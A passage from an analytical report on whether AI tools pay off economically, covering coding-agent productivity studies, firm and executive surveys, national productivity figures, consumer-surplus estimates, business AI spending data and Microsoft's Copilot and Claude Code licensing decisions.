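The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't meeting the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. To estimate how much of the increase in output came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with colleagues' output in the same months. By this estimate, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once, and AI could have caused some of that too. The exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and other statistical methods put the average gain from adoption as low as 14%.

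Output roughly tripled among the heaviest users of AI coding tools but did not rise among the lightest. Adopting the tools raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022, compared with 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. That fits METR's first trial, in which experienced developers worked on old projects and took longer when they used AI.

The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not detect code that works today and is hard to maintain in three years. A larger data set, from the analytics company Faros AI, is more worrying. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), it covered 22,000 developers and showed that by May 2026 review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request were all growing several times faster than output.

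Agents may not have caused all of this. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers on projects that adopted agents with 228 on projects that showed no agent activity. Reviews became faster and more permissive in both groups. Developers on the projects with agents did somewhat more testing and wrote 77% longer descriptions of their changes.

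Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that Microsoft engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's similar Copilot tool in January 2026 merged 24% more pull requests over the next four months than they would have otherwise. These engineers already had an older version of Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is on top of any gain from that version. All three researchers work for Microsoft, and they acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

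### Trials of newer agents

Few randomised trials have tested the coding agents of 2026. The largest recent trial involved social scientists, who write code to analyse data. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (7 December 2026) reports that 400 of them received two months of free access to Claude Code, starting in March. Six months later, this group had started 14% more data-based projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

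Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the benefit may come later. The trial probably understates what agents can do, because 35% of the control group also used AI for data analysis, compared with 42% of those with free access. Still, the pattern resembles what Chen and Stratton found in software firms, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in a better result.

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a smaller test with robotics developers at a company, found that an agent did not help them complete more tasks, work faster or build programs that functioned better. Many of the developers had little experience with agents, and the quality of the code they wrote with AI improved between the first day of testing and the second. Only one task went at least as well with the agent as without AI on both days, and it involved writing highly repetitive code to a plan the developers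 already understood.

Users' opinions are much more favourable. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) reports on a company that tried Claude Code with 500 staff over five months, where 89% of developers said it contributed moderately or significantly to their efficiency. Given the results of METR's first trial, that figure is better evidence that developers like the tool than that it saves them time.

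### A developer's gain against the bill

The same evaluation says that coding takes up 30% to 40% of the time on a software project, which limits what faster coding can save. Take 35%, or 56 hours of a 160-hour month, and again value an hour at $60:

| Monthly AI bill | Hours it must save | Cut needed in coding time |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 3.3 | 6% |
| $856 | 14.3 | 25% |
| $2,000 | 33.3 | 60% |
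| $10,200 | 170 | Impossible |

If a developer saves 18% of their coding time, as METR estimates for returning developers, they get back about ten hours a month, worth $605. That covers a $200 subscription three times over but not an $856 bill. The 4% estimate for new developers is worth $134, which covers neither. Both estimates are probably too low, for the reasons METR gives. But even if coding took no time, the developer would get back only 56 hours, worth $3,360. A bill above that can pay off only if agents also speed up other work or take on valuable jobs that the firm wouldn't otherwise have attempted, as GitHub says of its rewrite.

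The company with the $856 bill probably does better than the table suggests. If AI raised output by 50%, about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests were extra, and each extra one cost about $61 in tokens. Without AI, a developer costing $9,600 a month would have produced about 30, at $316 each. The spending pays for itself if an extra pull request is worth at least a fifth as much as an ordinary one, or nearly two-fifths if each also takes a colleague an hour to review. If AI raised output by only 14%, each extra pull request cost $157 in tokens and has to be worth almost two-thirds as much as an ordinary one, not counting review time.

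Those are average returns, and additional spending seems to bring much smaller ones. Agarwal and colleagues tracked the token use of 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, for five weeks in mid-2026. When an engineer used twice as many tokens in a week, commits rose by only about 10%. If 10% more commits are worth 10% of a developer's $9,600 monthly cost, doubling token use is worth $960 a month. Going from $200 to $400 a month would then yield a net gain of $760, going from $856 to $1,712 would gain about $100, and going from $2,000 to $4,000 would lose more than $1,000.

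The calculation is rough because a busy week may cause an engineer to use more tokens, rather than the other way round, and because commits leave out much of what agents do. In nearly nine out of ten evaluations of an agent, JetBrains staff in technical jobs said they had also used it for work such as analysis, research or planning. But among engineers with similar numbers of commits, heavy users consumed at least 39 times as many tokens as light ones. Agarwal and colleagues advise companies not to judge engineers by their token use, but a minimum spending target like Salesforce's does roughly that.

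## Do the gains show up in company results?

A company gains from faster work only if it sells more, spends less or charges more for better work. Trials that time people doing tasks can't show whether this happened, so economists have turned to payroll records, surveys of executives and national statistics. Most of the effects they have found so far are small.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked monthly records of pay and hours from Denmark's statistics office to surveys that asked workers whether they used AI chatbots and how much time they saved. The average saving was about 3% of working time. Fisher (2025) gives the figure as 2.8%, or 13 minutes of an eight-hour day.

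The 40% time saving in Noy and Zhang's writing trial would amount to the same 2.8% of working time if such tasks took up 7% of the week. According to Futurism, Humlum has said that AI speeds up writing and coding but saves much less time across a wider range of occupations.

Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), the revised version of the study, covers 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect, including software development, marketing and teaching. The pay records run to December 2024. Chatbot users earned more than other workers, but they already did before ChatGPT existed. The researchers therefore compared how pay changed for users and similar non-users in the same occupation. They found no difference in pay or hours, and their data rule out an average effect on pay larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who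 said they saved more than an hour a day. They also found no effect when they compared workplaces instead of individuals.

If employers had passed on the whole 3% saving, users' pay would have risen by more than is consistent with the data, and if they had used it to cut staff time, hours would probably have fallen. Employers could still have gained from more or better output, which records of pay and hours don't show. The study also covers only the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, before most firms had agents.

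Some of the time AI saved went into new work it had created, which reduced the net gain. About 35% of the new tasks workers described involved reviewing AI output or checking that its use followed the rules. For teachers, that included detecting homework written by a chatbot.

### What executives report

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through panels that central banks run. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% said it had not changed their productivity (volume of sales per employee) over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%.

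The 89% includes firms that used no AI. If all the firms that reported an effect used AI, they made up about 16% of users. The survey's definition of AI also includes robots and image processing, and only 41% of firms used language models to write text. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The survey is therefore good evidence about light use of the tools available before 2026, but weak evidence about firms that run agents all day.

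The average is also imprecise. Executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted a large effect as 7.5%, a small one as 2.5% and "no impact" as zero. If every firm that answered "no impact" had gained 0.5%, which few executives would notice, the true average would be about 0.74%.

Even a gain of 0.29% could pay for a small AI bill. With an hour of work again costing $60, a full-time employee costs $9,600 a month. If 1% more output per employee is worth 1% of that cost, a firm needs these gains to break even:

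| Monthly AI bill per employee | Productivity gain needed |
|---|---|
| $16.32 (median firm in Ramp's October data) | 0.17% |
| $30 | 0.31% |
| $200 | 2.1% |
| $856 | 8.9% |
| $10,200 (median among Ramp's top 1% of firms) | 106% |

A typical firm could therefore be getting its money's worth from AI without its chief executive noticing any change. But if a firm with bills in the last two rows sees no effect on output after a year or two, it is probably overspending.

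The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and American executives expect about 2.3%. Their past forecasts of sales and employment have been fairly accurate, which is a reason to take these seriously, but the effect of a new technology is harder to forecast than sales a year ahead. In June 2026 Yotzov and colleagues said they planned to repeat the survey every six months, with the next round from May to July, and to add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea.

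The consulting firm PwC (2026) found benefits at many more companies. It surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries in the autumn of 2025 and gave larger economies more weight. Over the previous 12 months, 30% reported higher revenue from AI, 26% reported lower costs and 12% reported both. PwC emphasised the 56% who reported neither.

44% of chief executives reported some benefit to PwC, while only 11% of firms reported any change in sales per employee to Yotzov's team. PwC's standard was easier to meet, because a company whose revenue and workforce both grew by 5% because of AI would count as a success even though its sales per employee had not changed. PwC's companies were also fairly large, and at least 63% of them had annual revenue of $100 million or more.

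PwC concluded that most companies aren't yet seeing a financial return on AI, but it didn't ask how much they had gained or spent, so its survey can't measure a return. A company that spent $2 million to earn an extra $1 million would count as a success. A company that used the time it saved to give customers better service at the same price would count among the 56% that reported no financial gain.

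PwC also reports that companies with both benefits had used AI more widely. For example, 44% of them had applied it to their own products and services, compared with 17% of the others. PwC recommends deploying AI across the whole business, but it also sells that advice. The benefits could also have led to the wider use, since a company whose first projects succeed has good reason to start more.

### Gains that executives see and revenue doesn't show

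A survey of nearly 750 finance executives, mostly American, suggests that company leaders, too, may overestimate AI's effects. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked the executives how much AI had raised productivity at their firms, and the average answer for 2025 was 1.8%. The executives' answers about how much AI had changed revenue and the number of employees implied a smaller productivity gain, about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

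Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably arises because revenue responds late and doesn't yet reflect improvements in quality. Finance executives may also be overestimating the gains. In METR's first trial, programmers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and finance executives are further from the work than those programmers were. Competition could also explain some of the gap, because a firm that becomes more efficient may cut its prices and see no rise in revenue.

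The gains in revenue per employee were largest at firms that had bought AI to improve their products or reach customers, rather than just to cut costs. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that saved hours may be the wrong measure of AI's benefits to a firm. The executives expected the revenue-based gains to roughly double in 2026.

### Do 95% of AI pilots fail?

In August 2025, *The GenAI Divide*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, alarmed investors by reporting that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Many people repeated this as "95% of AI pilots fail". Fortune (2025) argued that investors had misread the report as a criticism of AI as a whole.

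The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at industry conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. They reported how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool:

| Share of organisations that had | General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated the tool | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 50% | 20% |
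| Put it into use successfully | 40% | 5% |

The 95% figure, from the bottom right of the table, counts organisations that never ran a pilot as failures. Of those that piloted a custom tool, one in four succeeded, compared with four in five of those that piloted a general chatbot.

A custom tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The researchers looked for an effect about six months after the pilot, which is early for a project that changes how a company works. They relied on interviews, not company accounts, and described the figures as only directionally accurate. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, it represents about three organisations, and the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 16% because of sampling error alone.

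NANDA, the group behind the report, designs protocols that would let AI agents work together across the internet. The report attributed many of the failures to tools that don't remember or learn from their users, a problem that NANDA's kind of technology is meant to solve. NANDA's interest in this explanation is a reason to want better evidence for it, though the explanation may still be right.

The report does support the narrower claim that in early 2025 many companies struggled to turn trials of custom AI tools into tools their staff used. But a 95% failure rate doesn't mean that 95% of the money was wasted, because companies run pilots to find out cheaply what works. If each pilot costs $50,000 and one in 20 succeeds, each success costs $1 million on average, which is a good investment if the tool saves $3 million.

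### How a gain gets lost

Of the Danish chatbot users, 85% said they mostly spent the time they saved on other job tasks. But sensible people do their most valuable tasks first, so the freed time goes to work that wasn't worth doing before. If an hour normally produces $60 of value and the freed hour goes to tidying old files, worth $15, the firm gains a quarter of what you would estimate by valuing the saved hour at the usual rate. The firm gains more only if a manager finds more valuable work for people to do.

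The slow parts of a job also limit how much faster the whole can go. Suppose coding takes up 30% of a developer's job and AI makes it twice as fast. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 70 hours of other tasks and 15 hours of coding, or 85 hours in total. In the original 100 hours, the developer can do 100 ÷ 85 = 1.18 times as much, a gain of about 18%. More generally, if AI makes a share s of the job k times as fast,

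output = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k).

| Speed of coding | Gain in total output when coding is 30% of the job |
|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 18% |
| 5 times as fast | 32% |
| 10 times as fast | 37% |
| Instant | 43% |

Going from twice to ten times as fast only doubles the gain here. The effect on the whole company is smaller. If developers account for a fifth of its payroll, saving 15 of every 100 developer hours saves 3% of its labour.

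The formula assumes that the developer can use the freed hours for the rest of the job, but often someone else does that part. If developers send 130 changes a month to reviewers who can handle only 100, the company releases 100, as before, and the other 30 wait. Chen and Stratton found such a queue at code review.

AI can also move work from one person to another. In September 2025, researchers from Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, used the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to fix it. Suppose an analyst uses AI to write a report in one hour instead of two, and three colleagues then each spend an extra half hour working out what it means. A study that timed only the analyst would record a gain of one hour, even though the company lost half an hour overall.

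In a survey of 1,150 American employees, 40% said they had received workslop, AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance, in the previous month. Each case took nearly two hours to deal with, and the researchers put the cost at $186 a month per affected employee. Averaged over all employees, that is about $75 a month, more than twice the price of a $30-a-month AI assistant. But these figures rest on employees' own estimates. Colleagues also sent each other bad reports before AI existed, so the relevant cost is the increase since then, which the survey didn't measure.

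Finally, a company can use AI well without earning more, if competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers. Suppose two accounting firms each spend $100 to prepare a tax return and charge $110. AI lowers the cost to $90 for both, including the price of the tool. One firm cuts its price to win business, the other follows, and both end up charging $100. Customers save $10 per return, but each firm still earns $10 per return, so neither firm's accounts show any profit from AI. Both firms still need the tool, because a firm without it would spend $100 to prepare a return that sells for $100. Flat profits are therefore better evidence that a firm's rivals have the same tool than that the tool is useless.

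### Will the returns come later?

Computers took a long time to affect productivity too. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth sped up in the 1990s, after firms had reorganised around computers. Economists disagree about how important this was, and Robert Gordon has argued that computers never matched the great inventions of the past.

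*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why such a delay could happen and why the statistics would exaggerate it. To benefit from a major new technology, a firm must redesign its processes, train its staff and write new software. This work takes time and money now, but statisticians mostly don't count the result as an investment, so productivity appears to fall. When the new processes start to produce benefits, measured productivity rises faster than actual productivity. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like the letter J.

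For example, a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to reorganise its work for a year, and output falls to $9 million. Two years later, all 100 are back at their usual jobs and produce $11.5 million. Measured productivity first falls by 10%, so the project would look like a failure after one year. It then rises by 28%, although the lasting improvement over the original level is 15%.

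"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that counting unrecorded investment related to computers and software would raise the measured level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. This large correction depends on inferring the value of those investments.

Some evidence about AI fits their account. The software company that He and colleagues studied reorganised its code review around AI, and its pull requests increased far more than those of the average firm that adopted agents. The 22% of chief executives who told PwC that AI had raised their costs could be in the dip of the J-curve. They could also have bought something that doesn't work, which would look the same in the first year.

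The J-curve is useful as a theory only if some result would count against it. Three would:

- Firms that reorganised early don't pull ahead. By 2028, say, companies that redesigned their work in 2024 and 2025 should have grown faster than similar companies that only bought subscriptions. Researchers would have to compare each firm with its own earlier trend, because well-run firms were growing faster anyway. Yotzov and colleagues found that the more productive British firms were already more likely to use AI.
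- Revenue never catches up with the gains that executives report. If Baslandze and colleagues are right about the delay, the part of 2025's 1.8% gain that was missing from revenue should appear in 2026 or 2027. If the same firms still can't find it by then, overestimation becomes the better explanation.
- Firms aren't making the hidden investment. A company that buys subscriptions and changes nothing else has no reason to expect a late reward. A column on the finance executives' survey for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, notes that many firms adopt AI by renting it from providers, with less spending on hardware and in-house software than in earlier technology booms.

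The comparison with computers also has a weakness, because AI tools change every few months. A firm could reorganise around a database and use it for ten years, but a process designed around the chatbots of 2024 may already be obsolete. Such rapid change could delay the returns further, or some firms could keep paying to reorganise and never see a return.

### National productivity

American labour productivity, the output from an hour of work, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An annual rate assumes the quarter's growth continues for a full year, so the actual rise over the three months was about 0.9%. The change over a full year is more reliable because quarterly figures fluctuate, and it was 2.1%, as the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity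 up 2.1 percent* indicates.

Productivity growth of 2.1% is good but not extraordinary. American productivity grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, about 0.6 percentage points less. AI could account for all of that difference, none of it, or more than all of it if something else was holding productivity back.

Factors other than AI could also explain the rise in productivity. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) reports that productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, so the growth began before most firms used AI. Hiring has also been weak. When companies meet rising demand without adding staff, output per hour rises, whether they use AI, use older software or push their existing staff harder.

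Executives at American firms told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had raised their firms' productivity by less than 0.3% over the three years to late 2025, or under 0.1 points a year. By this rough measure, AI would explain less than a twentieth of the latest 2.1% productivity growth. The executives expected a gain of roughly 2.3% over the following three years, or about 0.75 points a year. If AI is already adding that much, it explains about a third of the growth.

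Economists' forecasts cover an even wider range. Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI is likely to affect by the average cost saving on each. He estimated that AI would add at most 0.66% to American productivity over ten years, which is too little to notice in any single year. His measure also accounts for firms' capital, so it isn't exactly comparable with output per hour. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs predicted that generative AI could add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth for a decade. AI probably isn't adding that much yet. If it had contributed 1.5 points to the latest growth rate of 2.1%, everything else would have contributed only 0.6, less than half the average rate before the pandemic.

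Comparing industries would give stronger evidence. If AI is responsible, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use it most, such as software, finance and professional services. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter, which fits that pattern, but it had already been weak for a decade before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain much of the gap between manufacturing and those industries.

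## What are users and firms willing to pay for AI?

Someone who pays $20 for a month of ChatGPT presumably expects it to be worth at least $20. They may be wrong, but if they renew for a tenth month, they can base that decision on nine months of experience. Payments can therefore reveal value that company accounts and productivity statistics miss, such as the value of a clearer letter to a landlord.

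A payment is weaker evidence of AI's value when the buyer isn't the user. In the Copilot trial at 66 firms, 10% of the employees with a licence never used it, and a firm that renews every licence pays for those people too. Employees may also make requests at the firm's expense that they would never pay for themselves. Payments for bundles are also weaker evidence. If a supplier adds an AI assistant to its office software and charges $3 more for the package, a customer who needs the software pays the $3 whether or not they want the assistant. A firm that spends $50,000 on a pilot is mainly buying information, which can be sensible even if it expects the tool to fail.

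Most chatbot users pay nothing at all, so researchers have to find out what the tools are worth to them in some other way.

### What would it take to give up AI for a month?

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users of generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The smallest payment a person would take is called their willingness to accept.

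Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the results over time, explains why the amount people would accept to give up AI measures consumer surplus. This surplus is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay for it. A subscriber who gives up AI also saves the fee, so someone who gets $50 of value from a $20 plan should accept their surplus of about $30.

The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the answers. Rearranged, it is

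share refusing an offer of p dollars = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ m)<sup>b</sup>),

where m is the median, the offer that half of users would refuse, and b determines how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The area under the curve from $0 to $500 gives the average value per user. Multiplying that by the number of users and by 12 months gives the national total:

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
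| Average value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to Nguyen. The growth since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

Collis and Brynjolfsson had earlier estimated a consumer surplus of $97 billion for 2024, in a newspaper article that Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes. They compared it with roughly $7 billion of American revenue from generative AI at four large providers. According to slides by Collis, about 44% of users at that stage would have given up the tools for a month for $1, while 12% would have refused $400.

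### How far to trust the estimate

The average in the 2026 survey is 11 times the median because a minority of users would turn down very large sums. The published average and median imply that b is about 0.41, and that about $60 of the $124.50 average comes from the part of the curve between $200 and $500, where the survey tested no sums. The curve also implies that about 17% of users would refuse $500, but the researchers report that 12% did. This mismatch tends to make the average too high, while counting nobody's value as more than $500 tends to make it too low.

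*What AI is actually worth*, a blog post by stevenc81, points out that using the median instead of the average cuts the total from $172 billion to $16 billion. But multiplying the median by the number of users doesn't give the total. If nine people value a tool at $1 and one values it at $991, together they value it at $1,000, while ten times the median is $10. The median is the better guide to the typical user, who would give up AI for a month for about the price of lunch.

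The blogger also objects that about half of the respondents use AI for work, so some of the value goes to their employers. That is partly right, although employees keep some of the benefit. After several such corrections, the blogger estimates $25 billion a year, with a range of $5 billion to $60 billion.

A more basic problem is that nobody in the survey had to give anything up. Brynjolfsson (2025) describes an earlier version of the method, for other digital goods, in which participants' choices had real consequences. People who answer online surveys may also be keener on technology than most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that such biases probably affected both surveys equally, which makes the growth in value more reliable than its level. (Even the growth in the median is uncertain, because the paper gives the 2025 figure as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another.)

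### Why so few people pay

In the March 2026 survey, 25.5% of AI users had a paid subscription, but about 44% would refuse $20 to go without AI for a month, according to the fitted curve. The second figure is higher partly because those who refuse the $20 keep all their access to AI, while a subscription adds only the improvement over a free chatbot. People also tend to demand more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it.

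The survey asked about giving up every AI tool at once, so the $124.50 is not a price that OpenAI or Anthropic could charge. Someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of different chatbots valued AI, and people who used several didn't value it significantly more than people who used one. As long as the products are such close substitutes, competition will leave much of the surplus with users.

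The share of users who pay doesn't show how long they keep paying. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, 54% of those who joined at the same time are left after a year. If 15% cancel each month, only 14% are left. In either case, a provider could report a growing number of subscribers if enough new people signed up. Cancellations by people who have subscribed for several months are the most informative, since those people know what they are giving up.

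### Would you give up 29% of your salary?

Technical workers report much higher values than the general public. In METR's survey of 349 of them in early 2026, the median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, or $2,900 for someone who earns $10,000 a month.

The answer is consistent with what the same people said about their work. The lowest of their three median estimates was that AI made their work 1.4 times as valuable, so losing AI would reduce its value by about 29% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.29). But respondents could have overestimated AI's value in both answers.

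METR calls this evidence weak for several reasons. It didn't know what respondents earned, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate their pay from their employer and location. Answers varied enormously, and some people offered more than their entire estimated wage. Employees' willingness to pay is also a poor measure of the value of their output, because most of that value goes to their employer. For example, a programmer might sensibly refuse to pay $500 for a tool that earns the company $5,000.

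METR suggests that a better survey would take AI away from some respondents for a month, include employers, and ask about other work tools. Asking about other tools would provide a comparison for the 29% figure, since programmers might give up just as much to keep their search engine.

### Large bills as a test of demand

In 2026, many employers had to decide whether to keep paying large metered bills. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that GitHub moved Copilot to usage-based billing, and heavy users were shocked to see what their use cost. Uber capped employees' AI use after going over budget. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of token use because staff had been running throwaway tasks to climb it.

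Amazon's experience suggests that budgets are better evidence of willingness to pay than token counts. Employees start most business AI use, as Stevens found, but they don't pay for it. A manager who renews or raises the budget after seeing the bill is making a more deliberate decision than an employee who uses the tool.

Most businesses in Ramp's data spend too little on AI for the decision to buy it to be difficult. According to Kharazian, 56.8% of the businesses paid for some form of AI in October 2026. The median paying firm spent about $16 per employee that month, and the median within the top 10% was $801. A firm that pays $16 needs to believe only that AI saves each employee 16 minutes a month, so its purchase is weak evidence of large gains.

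In September, Ramp reported that median AI spending among the top 1% of firms had fallen by 9.7%, from $7,976 per employee in July to $7,205 in August. Commentators took this as a sign that the heaviest buyers were cutting back, but Ramp pointed out that many engineers take holidays in August.

The figures were also provisional. By early November, Ramp's dashboard showed $8,568 for August, 19% above the first figure, and $9,568 for September. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) still described July as the peak, so spending may really have dipped over the summer. But October's median was $10,200, higher than any of these figures, so any cutback by the heaviest spenders was brief.

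A firm that spends $10,200 a month per employee on AI, after months of public argument about its cost, probably believes it is getting something valuable, but it might be wrong. Kharazian describes the top 1% as largely venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. Their investors often accept losses in return for fast growth, so these firms may be betting on gains they haven't seen yet.

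Demand outside programming is harder to establish. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and their spending was below its summer high. Customer support grew from 0.8% of the total in June to 13.3% in October. Support managers can compare the cost of solving a problem with and without AI more easily than most managers can, so if they keep buying, that would suggest AI is worth its price to them. Four months is too short to tell whether they will, and some of the spending may be on pilots.

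### Which frontier use was not worth its price?

Some firms seem to have kept spending on AI while deciding that the best models cost too much. In Ramp's data, frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% to 45% in late summer, and businesses told Ramp they were making cheaper models the default. But the share was still higher than at the start of July, so the fall reversed only part of a recent rise.

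The first month of sales of Fable 5, then the most capable model available, is stronger evidence. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (August 2026) reports that Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. Those shares imply that a Fable token cost about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models. For most work, buyers either thought the better model wasn't worth twice the price or hadn't tried it yet.

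GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens but only 23% of spending on the company's models, so a Sol token cost slightly less than the average for OpenAI's other models. Its popularity therefore doesn't show that businesses will pay extra for a frontier model.

Buyers appear willing to pay frontier prices for some tasks and not for others. Ramp's conclusion that Fable had revealed a new upper bound on what businesses would spend goes too far, because some firms did pay the higher price and a month is little time to test a model and move work to it. Frontier models also still accounted for more than two-thirds of spending in October, though this can't be compared directly with the 45% share of tokens, since frontier tokens generally cost more.

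A buyer who moves a task to a cheaper model may still have been right to pay for a frontier model earlier. Suppose a frontier model produces a result worth $10 for $4, while a cheap model produces one worth $5 for $1. The frontier model is the better choice because it leaves the buyer $6 ahead instead of $4. If a new cheap model then produces a result worth $9 for $1, the buyer should switch, because the new model leaves them $8 ahead.

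Kharazian told Roytburg much the same thing in September. He said businesses will pay high prices, but they compare the options on the market, and the mid-priced models are also very good.

Some of the earlier use was still probably wasteful. If a firm changes the default and employees carry on with a cheaper model that was already available, the firm had been paying for quality those tasks didn't need. This is evidence against using frontier models for everything, but not against using AI, since the same firms kept buying tokens. In the week ending 23 October, Ramp's dashboard showed businesses buying 37% more tokens than four weeks earlier and spending 8.9% more.

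### Microsoft's cancelled licences

Microsoft decided to cancel most of its Claude Code licences in the best-known cutback of 2026. It had given thousands of employees access in December 2025. In May it told the division behind Windows, Microsoft 365, Outlook, Teams and Surface to stop using Claude Code by the end of June and move to GitHub Copilot CLI, Microsoft's own coding agent.

The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* reports that the official reason was to consolidate on one tool, but sources said that saving money before the end of the financial year was also a major reason. The deadline fits this account, since Microsoft's financial year ends on 30 June (Windows Central, *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI*). The developers preferred Claude Code, and Copilot CLI still lacked some of its features.

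Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem*, covered the cancellations under a headline saying that AI costs more than human employees. The cancellations don't support that claim, because Microsoft replaced one AI agent with another. At most, they show that Microsoft didn't think Claude Code's advantage over its own product was worth the extra cost. Even that may not apply to other buyers, since few of them have a rival product to promote.

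The case would be easier to judge if Microsoft had been paying for results. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that she would like business customers to stop counting tokens and pay only for completed work. If a firm paid $2 for each customer problem an agent solved, and kept paying after checking that the problems stayed solved, that would be good evidence that a solved problem was worth at least $2 to the firm. A token bill provides no such evidence about any particular task, because it also covers failed attempts and throwaway requests.

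## Is adoption driven more by marketing than by usefulness?

Sceptics such as Ed Zitron argue that AI has spread because companies sold it hard, not because it is useful. That charge is too broad to test, since sellers advertise useful products too, but it contains narrower claims that evidence can support or undermine:

| Claim | What should happen if it is true |
|---|---|
| Sellers win customers by exaggerating benefits or hiding choices | Customers leave once they know the facts |
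| Firms buy AI to impress investors or copy rivals | Firms announce a lot, use little and cancel after a year or two |
| Staff use AI because managers tell them to | Use drops when the targets end, and few people use it unasked |

Advertising alone is weak evidence of whether marketing or usefulness drives adoption. Suppose a provider spends $60 on advertising to win each subscriber to a $20 monthly plan, and keeps $10 a month after running costs. It loses money on anyone who leaves before six months, so it has more reason to advertise a product that people will keep. That reasoning fails if people keep paying because they don't know they have a choice.

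### Copilot in home subscriptions

In October 2024, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the Australian home plans of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. The Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 a year, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. A year later, Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, took Microsoft to court.

The regulator alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they had to either pay more for a plan with Copilot or cancel. Subscribers could also keep their existing features at the old price on a "Classic" plan, but they learned of it only if they began to cancel. If all 2.7 million renewed at the higher price, they paid an extra A$108 million to A$135 million a year, and some of them may never have opened Copilot.

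Gina Cass-Gottlieb, who chairs the regulator, believes many customers would have chosen Classic if they had known about it. The regulator told the court that hiding the plan "minimised the number of consumers opting out", according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. Microsoft admitted that it "could have been clearer" (TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes to 365 users over confusing software tiers*) and offered customers a refund if they switched.

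The number of subscribers who accepted the offer to switch to the cheaper plan would be better evidence of Copilot's value to them than the number who renewed. It would still overstate that value, because anyone who ignored the offer stayed on the more expensive plan. A fair test would be to show subscribers both plans at renewal, with neither selected in advance.

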